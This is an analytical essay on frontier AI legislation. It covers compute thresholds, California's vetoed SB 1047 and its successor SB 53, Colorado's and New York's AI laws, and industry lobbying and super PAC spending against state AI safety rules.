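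The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to be a good guide. Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones.

A compute threshold that misses a dangerous model is a more serious problem if regulators have no other way to act on that model. Under the EU AI Act, a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. SB 53 includes no similar power to add a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of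 Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), but only if it was a frontier model. The government would need some other authority to stop an equally dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

The American laws are better at avoiding the opposite mistake, burdening developers who pose little danger. Their revenue tests reserve the heavier duties for large companies. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers also depend on spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. But revenue and spending indicate whether a developer can afford to comply, not how dangerous its models are, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI development but had no revenue would be in neither tier.

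### Who can move the line

Drafters who expect a numerical threshold to become outdated can let someone update it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that Congress could put a general definition in the statute and let an agency write and revise a more detailed one. Existing measures vary in how much updating they allow.

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the most freedom to change the threshold. The Commission can raise or lower it through a delegated act, which becomes law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. SB 1047 would similarly have let a state agency set a new compute threshold by regulation from 2027, although the $100 million test would have remained.

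SB 53, the California law that replaced it, is less flexible. It requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, preferring tests that are simple, that outsiders can check, and that developers can apply before they start training. Only the legislature can adopt a recommendation. The June 2026 federal draft has a similar arrangement, with annual recommendations starting by 2028. Under the 2025 federal bill, which is even more restrictive, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

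The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and decide whether an increase was warranted. The bill says the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Such advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it. By contrast, the bill's auditors would have to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and would lose their licences if the technology made those methods obsolete.

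The restriction lets a company that is currently exempt plan without worrying that an official will suddenly bring it under the law. But an official who disliked the law could change the numbers to exempt nearly every company, unless a court found that the new numbers did not meet the bill's criteria.

These clauses have had little use so far. The Commerce Department came closest to using one in September 2024, when it proposed detailed reporting rules under Biden's order. The proposal raised the network speed in the definition of a large computing cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, but kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models. Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rules. The European Commission had not changed its threshold by August 2025, when the duties for these models began. California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In early September, LegiScan's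 *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act beyond referral to two House committees.

### Did the veto discredit the threshold?

Soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the policy writer Anton Leicht warned in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* that compute thresholds might be "politically damaged goods". Newsom had criticised them on the record, so opponents of any later bill that used them could point out its resemblance to SB 1047 and quote him. Leicht added that the usual defence of thresholds, that nobody has a better test, persuades only people who already want a law, since anyone content with no law has no need to suggest an alternative.

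He also thought the next safety bills would probably include compute thresholds anyway, and they did. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. New York and Illinois followed, as did both of Obernolte and Trahan's bipartisan proposals. Newsom's expert group helped by reporting in June 2025 that training compute was the most attractive of the tests based on a model's cost, although it worked best in combination with others.

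If Leicht's warning meant that compute thresholds would become hard to enact, it was wrong. A weaker version is harder to rule out, because the duties attached to the threshold became lighter. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025) explains that SB 1047 would have required developers to take care to avoid catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A crude threshold is easier to accept when a company covered by mistake only has to write a report. Legislators may therefore have accepted lighter duties to keep the threshold, or they may have wanted lighter duties for other reasons and never cared much about the threshold.

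Leicht cautioned that Newsom's stated reasons might not have been his real ones. The later laws make that suspicion more plausible, since a governor who seriously objected to regulating only the largest models would probably not have signed a later bill that did the same.

### Colorado's law without a number

Colorado's 2024 AI Act is a useful comparison because it had no compute threshold. Kohler calls the state the first mover on discrimination by AI. The act imposed a duty of care on those who develop or use "high-risk" systems, meaning those that materially affect people's access to things like jobs, loans, housing and insurance. A very simple program could qualify if an employer used it to choose whom to interview.

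Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and asked for improvements before it took effect. Within a month, he, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor in the state senate had promised to refine the act's definition of AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* reports that legislators could not agree on any substantive changes in 2025. Instead, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

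A federal lawsuit followed. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while the case continued. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* instead reports that the attorney general had confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer. On either account, companies had no immediate reason to comply, and no court had decided whether the act was valid.

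After two years of disagreement, Colorado's replacement for its AI law passed in less than two weeks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a senator introduced the bill on 1 May, the House passed it 57–6, the Senate gave final approval 34–1, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. It drops the earlier law's general duty of care. From 1 January 2027, organisations must tell people when they use an automated system to help make an important decision about them. Anyone who gets an unfavourable result can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a human review.

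The new law applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general still has to decide how much influence is enough. In August his office asked for comments on a low and a high standard, as 葉 describes. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, the January date still stood in late November, and the law has no exemption for small organisations.

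Colorado's legislators had more trouble with a flexible standard than other states have had so far with a fixed compute threshold. A compute threshold affects a handful of very large companies, and each can tell immediately whether it is covered. Colorado's standard left thousands of employers, banks and landlords unsure whether they were covered, which gave all of them a reason to object.

The repair left supporters of the original act with weaker duties, which will first become enforceable more than two and a half years after Polis signed the original act in 2024. These duties may still be more than Colorado would have had without that act, because legislators had a deadline that forced them to agree on something.

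### Entrenchment and ordinary amendment

A legal rule is entrenched when policymakers would now prefer a different one but keep it because the rule itself has made changing it difficult. A rule that lasts because people still think it is good, or haven't got round to changing it, is not entrenched. Colorado's first AI act had little chance to become entrenched. It had not taken effect when legislators agreed on a replacement, so few companies had built their procedures around it and almost nobody had a reason to defend it.

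SB 53 has been in force for nearly a year, long enough for companies to adapt to it. Raising its threshold would free some of them from its duties, which they would probably welcome. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would impose duties on developers who are now exempt. They would have a strong incentive to resist, partly because they had planned their models around the original threshold. The FRONTIER Act would add a legal obstacle. An official could raise the federal threshold without Congress, but only Congress could lower it, and states could not fill the gap with new frontier safety duties of their own.

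California's first review of its compute threshold could provide some evidence of whether such thresholds become entrenched. The worrying result would be if legislators agreed that a lower threshold was better but kept 10²⁶ because companies had arranged their work around it or other governments had copied it. If the Department of Technology recommends a lower threshold and the legislature adopts it, that is ordinary amendment, however long it takes. Rejecting the recommendation because legislators think 10²⁶ still picks out the right models wouldn't be entrenchment either.

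## Backlash and the case of California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have made California the first state to regulate frontier models. The governor vetoed it, so it couldn't entrench a weak legal test, but some observers thought it had done lasting harm by creating opponents who would stay organized afterward.

Backlash has to go beyond the opposition an issue would have met anyway, so a critic who thinks SB 1047 backfired would have to establish that:

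- opposition to regulating frontier models grew;
- the bill caused the growth;
- the cause of AI safety ended up worse off than if nobody had introduced the bill.

An ordinary defeat doesn't meet all these tests. A bill may lose to opponents who were already organized, leaving its supporters in roughly the same position as before. Opposition may also grow for unrelated reasons, such as an industry suddenly having more money at stake. A bill can also provoke new opponents but still help its cause if the fight wins allies or leads to a better law later.

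### The bill and its amendments

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means helping the legislator write and promote it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was linked to the non-profit that had organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Encode Justice was a group of young activists. The third, Economic Security California Action, was a progressive group that, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted the bill to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who couldn't afford their own. The blog relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, so its account is more reliable on their thinking than on their opponents' motives.

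CalMatters' *SB 1047* summarises the final version of the bill. The bill required developers to have a written safety plan and the ability to shut a covered model down before they trained it. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could sue them, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The bill also protected whistleblowers and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve new regulations.

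Under SB 1047, a critical harm had to be extreme, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

Legislators amended the bill ten times. An early version exempted developers who could certify, before training, that their model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a company can't test a model before training it. The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, which resolved the catch-22 by making every covered developer comply. The committee also clarified that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control. The possibility of such a requirement had worried open-source developers, who let other people download and modify their models.

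Wiener made larger concessions in August. According to Calvin's summary for one of the sponsors, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amendments removed the threat of prosecution for perjury and the plan for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Developers had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The attorney general could seek civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. But some amendments made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, and the first audits were due in 2026 instead of 2028.

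The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Opponents, supporters and the veto

By June the opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that it supported some of his aims, but that the federal government should deal with national security threats such as biological weapons. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

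Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), argued in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly that the tests and standards the law would rely on were "significantly underdeveloped", and that discouraging open-source models would strengthen the largest companies. They also thought the bill would do little to stop terrorists, who could download models published in other states. But they said they would support CalCompute, the whistleblower protections and the new public reporting requirements.

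Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. It would have applied strict standards to even the "most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He still agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that California might have to regulate on its own if Congress failed to.

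Astral Codex Ten considered Newsom's stated reasons for the veto insincere, because opponents had demanded that the bill exempt small developers and nobody had asked for it to cover them. It suspected that Newsom's wealthy allies, especially the investor Ron Conway, had influenced him. In KQED's *California Blinks*, the political scientist Thad Kousser offered a more mundane explanation. Newsom couldn't judge the technical dispute himself, and with so many people in the industry warning of harm, he may have thought a veto was safer.

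### Leicht's case that the bill backfired

Leicht, writing mainly about the veto's effects outside California, first expected it to give politicians elsewhere cover for inaction. If even California, with its commanding lead in AI, worried about the economic cost of safety rules, a country trying to catch up could say it couldn't afford them. Foreign politicians also tend to see California as left-wing and fond of regulation, so they might take the veto as a sign that the case for such rules was weak. Supporters had made this worse by calling SB 1047 a minimal bill, because sceptics could now say that even a minimal bill had been too much.

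He also thought the veto would raise doubts about enforcement. Most of the leading developers are in California, so another government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run might need the state's help. Nobody knew before SB 1047 whether California would cooperate, and the veto gave governments a reason to think it wouldn't.

Leicht's third concern was the new opposition. Before the debate over SB 1047, advocates could present safety rules as common sense that even the heads of AI companies accepted, and conservative politicians could support them without expecting much of a fight. During the debate, companies, open-source developers and sceptical academics formed a public alliance against the bill. Leicht thought this was the easiest fight supporters would ever have, because they had organised before their opponents. He believed the debate would have become polarised even if Newsom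 had signed the bill, but advocates would at least have had a law.

He was careful not to call the strategy a mistake just because it failed. The day before the veto, according to Astral Codex Ten, prediction markets gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law. Suppose signing it would have improved matters by g, compared with never introducing it, and a veto would make them worse by d. With a one-in-three chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile if

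g/3 > 2d/3,

or g > 2d. Anyone who thought the law would substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe could reasonably have taken that bet. The odds may also have looked better in February, when the sponsors had to decide.

Some of the bill's critics welcomed the change that Leicht feared. Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, thought that talk of catastrophe was giving way to a more pragmatic discussion. He cited the absence of apocalyptic language around that autumn's United Nations General Assembly as one sign. But most of those meetings took place before Newsom's decision, so the veto can't have caused the change in tone, though a changing mood may have made the veto easier.

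### What supporters thought they had gained

Astral Codex Ten was much more optimistic. Supporters had put their warnings on the record and forced their opponents to take a public position. They had also learned that voters agreed with them. Opponents had publicised a poll with slanted wording, but a second poll, whose wording people on both sides had agreed on, found that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

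The fight also changed some minds on the left. Socialists had accused people worried about AI catastrophe of exaggerating AI's power in order to help the companies selling it. That accusation was harder to believe once those people were fighting Google and Meta over the bill. The socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* published sympathetic articles, although the blog conceded that *Jacobin*'s writer already belonged to the effective altruism movement.

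After the veto, some supporters warned that the industry had rejected the mildest bill it would ever get. Dean Ball, a policy writer who agreed with the veto, responded in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*. He feared that safety advocates would ally with unions, campaigners against disinformation and other groups that disliked AI in general. Encode Justice had already recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union, some of whom dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk. Ball admitted that such an alliance might succeed, but thought it would turn a broadly pro-technology movement into "just another generic left-wing cause". He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers or transparency.

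Astral Codex Ten replied that Wiener had already weakened the bill considerably and that the companies had ignored his concessions. It asked Ball to show that any opponents would have accepted a slightly weaker version. Lofgren and Eshoo's letter had already provided some evidence for Ball's view by listing the parts of the bill they would support.

Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, also thought the failure held lessons for later bills. They wanted opponents to say how severe and how likely they expected AI's harms to be, and supporters to say how far they would restrict development. They pointed out that existing law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to harm others, so they thought the debate should focus on which safety practices satisfy that duty. They recommended keeping the bill's "trust but verify"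 approach, which let companies design their own precautions but required them to be open about what they did.

### The working group and SB 53

Newsom had promised to keep working on the problem, and soon after the veto he convened a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and Singer, 2025) lists its leaders as Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The blog Astral Codex Ten noted that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company, and joked that the group would never produce anything.

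The group published a draft report in March 2025. It published the final version in June after receiving public comments, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Like Kohler and Klaus, the group recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this approach, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), credits the group's report as a basis for the law.

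| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers write, follow and publish them | Large developers write, follow and publish them |
| Preventing catastrophe | Take reasonable care, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | No general duty |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down models under the developer's control | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
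| Customers of computing clusters | Operators must check them | Dropped |
| Serious incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the state's emergency services office |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| CalCompute | A group of experts plans it | A group of experts plans it |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new board |

The penalties also became much smaller. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and 30% for repeated violations. Because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been above $10 million. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

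SB 53 kept all three things that Lofgren and Eshoo had said they would support. It also resembled Ball's proposal, although it included transparency and whistleblower protection without audits. Ball was therefore right that a smaller bill could pass. Astral Codex Ten was right that supporters might win a law the following year, but the warning that the industry's next offer would be harsher was wrong.

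### New York copies the compromise

New York legislators passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The version they passed was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul began negotiations by proposing text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). Legislators recovered a few stronger provisions, and she signed the act on 19 December on the understanding that they would amend it the following month. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act dropped the ban on releasing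 unreasonably risky models. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

New York still went further than California in some respects. Its act requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and created a state office to oversee developers. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives the act's expected starting date as 1 January 2027.

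### Did opposition grow because of the bill?

Opposition to SB 1047 grew during 2024. The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May. In August, after Wiener had made his concessions, the Senate vote was 30–9. Because the bill lost only two supporters, most of the new opponents had probably not voted in May. In the Assembly, the first committee vote, in June, was 8–0, and the last, in August, was 11–3.

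These votes measure opposition to only one bill. A backlash against the cause should have made the next bill harder to pass, but SB 53, which was narrower, became law a year later. Anthropic endorsed it after being lukewarm about SB 1047, so narrowing the bill removed some of the opposition. Leicht's prediction of lasting opposition fits events outside Sacramento better, since AI companies and investors later funded super PACs and campaigned for federal preemption.

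It is harder to show that SB 1047 caused the opposition to grow. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic argued that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". It warned that associating protection against catastrophe with illogical rules was one of the worst things that could happen to the field. Anthropic had an interest in the bill, since it would have had to comply with it and had asked for many of the changes. But Kohler and Klaus, who had no such interest, also attributed the opposition partly to the early version's perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language.

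If drafting had been the main problem, the August amendments should have won over more opponents. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the improvements four days later but still opposed the bill. OpenAI objected that frontier models were a federal matter, which would have applied to almost any state safety law. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work, objections that would have applied just as broadly. The August letters are consistent with opposition to state safety laws in general, but also with groups being unwilling to stop after months of fighting SB 1047.

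Share prices also suggest that the bill's direct costs to large companies were not the main issue. Astral Codex Ten found that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by an average of 0.5% after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. If investors had given the bill a one-in-three chance of becoming law and expected it to reduce a company's value by 15%, the veto should have raised the share price by about 5%. The effect of a 2% expected loss would have been impossible to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement, and the comparison leaves out privately held start-ups. But large companies may have cared more about the precedent than about this bill, in which case another early bill would probably have provoked them too.

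Some of the opposition may have been unrelated to AI. Wiener was a potential rival to Nancy Pelosi's daughter for a seat in Congress, though KQED reports that Pelosi denied this was why she opposed his bill. Companies would probably have built up their state lobbying even without SB 1047, given that Bailey counted more than 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024.

### Was the cause worse off?

The later laws are weaker than SB 1047. The veto probably contributed, because it showed Wiener what Newsom would refuse to sign. It may also have affected New York's law, because Hochul could offer legislators the text of SB 53, which another Democratic governor had just signed. Without SB 53 as a model, she might have accepted more of the original RAISE Act, but she might also have vetoed it.

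Advocates in California were probably better off by the end of 2025 than they would have been without a bill in 2024. SB 1047 led Newsom to commit publicly to safety rules and to appoint experts whose advice he would find hard to ignore. It also gave Wiener a draft that opponents had already criticized in detail, so he knew which provisions they objected to least. He might have written something like SB 53 without this experience, but it's hard to see why he would have won a stronger law by the same date.

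It is more plausible that a modest transparency bill could have passed in 2024. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that year, so he did not oppose AI regulation in general. If such a bill could have passed, the sponsors lost a year by asking for too much. That would have been a strategic mistake, but doing nothing would not necessarily have been better.

Leicht's first two predictions about the veto of SB 1047 look weaker in hindsight. The veto gave other American states little excuse not to act, since New York's legislators passed a strong bill nine months later. California also now has a frontier AI law to enforce, which should reassure governments that doubted its willingness to cooperate. The veto's effect on other countries is much harder to judge, because the change of American president four months after the veto also made safety rules less popular.

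The most serious remaining possibility is that SB 1047 helped start the industry's national campaign. If that campaign eventually replaces state safety laws with something weaker, the bill could have set back AI safety regulation more than SB 53 advanced it. Nobody can observe what the companies would have done if Wiener had never introduced the bill, and other states are a poor comparison because their legislators and lobbyists were watching California.

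Lobbying records and interviews with company staff could help show how much SB 1047 contributed to the backlash. The bill deserves less of the blame if the largest companies were already hiring people to fight state AI bills in 2023, and more if they started in the summer of 2024 and kept those teams after the veto.

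## Industry counter-mobilization against state AI safety laws

Eleven months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a group of investors and AI executives launched a political network called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million and plans for several elections. If the early safety bills provoked them, the network is the clearest case of counter-mobilization in AI policy and a downside of acting early. But they might have organized anyway, in which case advocates could not have avoided this opposition by holding back.

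### Why an organization outlasts the bill that prompted it

When someone defeats a costly bill, every company in the industry benefits, including those that paid nothing. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that groups with a shared interest often fail to organize because each member is tempted to leave the expense to the others. Small groups with large stakes organize more easily, because a member's own gain may justify its contribution. A serious threat also helps, since it raises how much each company stands to lose.

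Much of the cost of opposing bills comes at the start, when someone has to recruit donors, hire staff and learn which legislators matter. Opposing another bill after that is comparatively cheap. In an invented example, setting up an organization costs $20 million and each campaign costs another $5 million. A bill would cost each of five firms $12 million, and a campaign would lower its chance of passing by 50 percentage points. The campaign is then worth $6 million to each firm, or $30 million in total, so the firms organize because they would have to spend only $25 million.

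The next year, a milder bill would cost each firm only $3 million. Defeating it would never have justified founding an organization. But with the organization already in place, a campaign worth $7.5 million to the five firms together costs only $5 million, so they fight this bill too. An ambitious early bill can therefore make later, more modest bills harder to pass, even if it fails. But if a larger threat would soon have brought the firms together anyway, the early bill only made them organize sooner.

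American business organized in this way in the 1970s, after Congress had passed major laws on pollution, workplace safety and consumer products. The heads of large companies founded the Business Roundtable, which still lobbies, in 1972. By one widely cited count, the number of firms with registered lobbyists in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to almost 2,500 in 1982. Business groups helped defeat a proposed consumer protection agency in 1978, but most of the earlier laws survived. The advocates of those laws had gained a lot by passing them before their opponents had organized.

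### Leading the Future

The network's first backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz had opposed California's SB 1047, and Astral Codex Ten suspected Conway of influencing Newsom's veto of the bill.

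Leading the Future has since raised more than $140 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups spending money on AI politics, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders, and another $25 million from Brockman and his wife Anna. These four people gave roughly half the money. With so few large donors, the network had little trouble with the free-rider problem Olson described.

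In its launch announcement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the political network Leading the Future promised to support "pro-innovation" candidates and oppose policies that would slow AI development or help China overtake the United States. It said it would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The network has one super PAC for Democratic candidates, another for Republicans, and a non-profit called Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes the non-profit as an offshoot for issue advertising, mainly in favor of federal instead of state regulation.

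The cryptocurrency industry had tried this approach with a super PAC called Fairshake. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, explains that Fairshake built up a very large fund and used it to punish candidates who favored strict regulation and reward possible allies in both parties. In 2024 it spent more than $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's spokesman.

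A fund like this can influence politicians without spending much on them. A legislator who has seen a colleague face millions of dollars of hostile advertising may decide not to introduce a bill without anyone outside her office knowing.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for an open seat in Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI bill, which Governor Hochul had not yet signed. According to Common Dreams, Bores, who had worked at the data analysis company Palantir, replied that if his opponents were "scared of people who understand their business regulating their business", they were giving themselves away.

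The network pledged $10 million to defeat Bores and spent a little over $8 million. According to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post by one of his supporters, the network's advertisements avoided the subject of AI regulation, which Democratic voters mostly favored. One attacked him for having worked at Palantir, although Lonsdale had co-founded that company. Avoiding AI regulation makes sense if the network was trying to warn other legislators, since they already knew why it was attacking Bores and voters didn't need to know.

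Groups that favored AI regulation spent even more on his side, with estimates ranging from about $13 million to $19 million depending on which groups are included. The contest became the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, on 23 June 2026, with 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39% (City & State, 2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies interested in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

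NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts Micah Lasher's win as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But Lasher was the favorite, and Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) lists the retiring congressman, Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg among his backers. Bloomberg spent $10 million, more than Leading the Future did.

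There is some evidence that the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved. He credited the backlash against it with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Jewish Insider also reported that spending by AI groups raised his profile. But Calvin was on Bores's side of the argument, and an assemblyman whom most voters don't know usually starts low in the polls. Bores's supporters also outspent his opponents, so much of the publicity may have come from them. The attacks contributed to that support too, because they gave donors an obvious reason to help him.

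It is also unclear how much the attacks frightened other legislators. Someone thinking of sponsoring a frontier AI bill could look at New York and expect opponents to spend $8 million against her, or expect supporters to spend even more in her favor. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia had refused to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure. He won a state senate race the same week, after criticizing AI super PACs throughout his campaign.

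Leading the Future, which spent more than $8 million against Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, later said that it supported the act. Hochul had narrowed the bill considerably before it became law, so the network could accept it without approving of the version that Bores first got through the legislature. It could also accept one state's law while asking Congress to override the others.

### Five attempts to override the states

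The network sought to elect friendly members of Congress in order to get federal AI policy instead of a state-by-state approach. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), its stated main goal was to support candidates of both parties who wanted this.

AI companies had sought relief from state AI rules before the network existed. OpenAI asked the White House for it in March 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version would instead have used federal money for AI and broadband to pressure states. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter moratorium with its main supporter, Ted Cruz, then opposed it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

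The moratorium failed partly because it was so broad. Its opponents included Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties, who wanted to keep laws on subjects such as deepfakes and child safety. Advocates of frontier safety laws could not have assembled such a large coalition on their own.

In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and President Trump called for a single federal standard. On 24 November, Build American AI began a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). The House leaders dropped preemption from their plans for the bill in early December because they did not have the votes.

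Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. The federal law it called for would leave states free to protect children and to set rules for their own purchases of AI. The order could not itself repeal state laws, so the industry still needed Congress to override them.

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have preempted state AI laws for only three years. In return, it would have put some existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July, and a Senate draft in September.

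By then, Congress had dozens of AI proposals in its two chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members more willing to regulate AI than before but did not expect a law soon. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on the cost of electricity.

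The November elections made a federal law that cancels state rules without replacing them much less likely. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they can block any preemption bill they dislike. But Trump can veto a strong federal safety law, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes this will produce a light-touch compromise. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

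State laws remain in force if Congress and the president can't agree, so deadlock favors the states that have already acted. Trahan's proposal for floor preemption would not give companies what they have asked for either, because they would still have to follow any stricter state law. Seventeen months after the Senate removed the moratorium, no federal statute overrode state AI laws.

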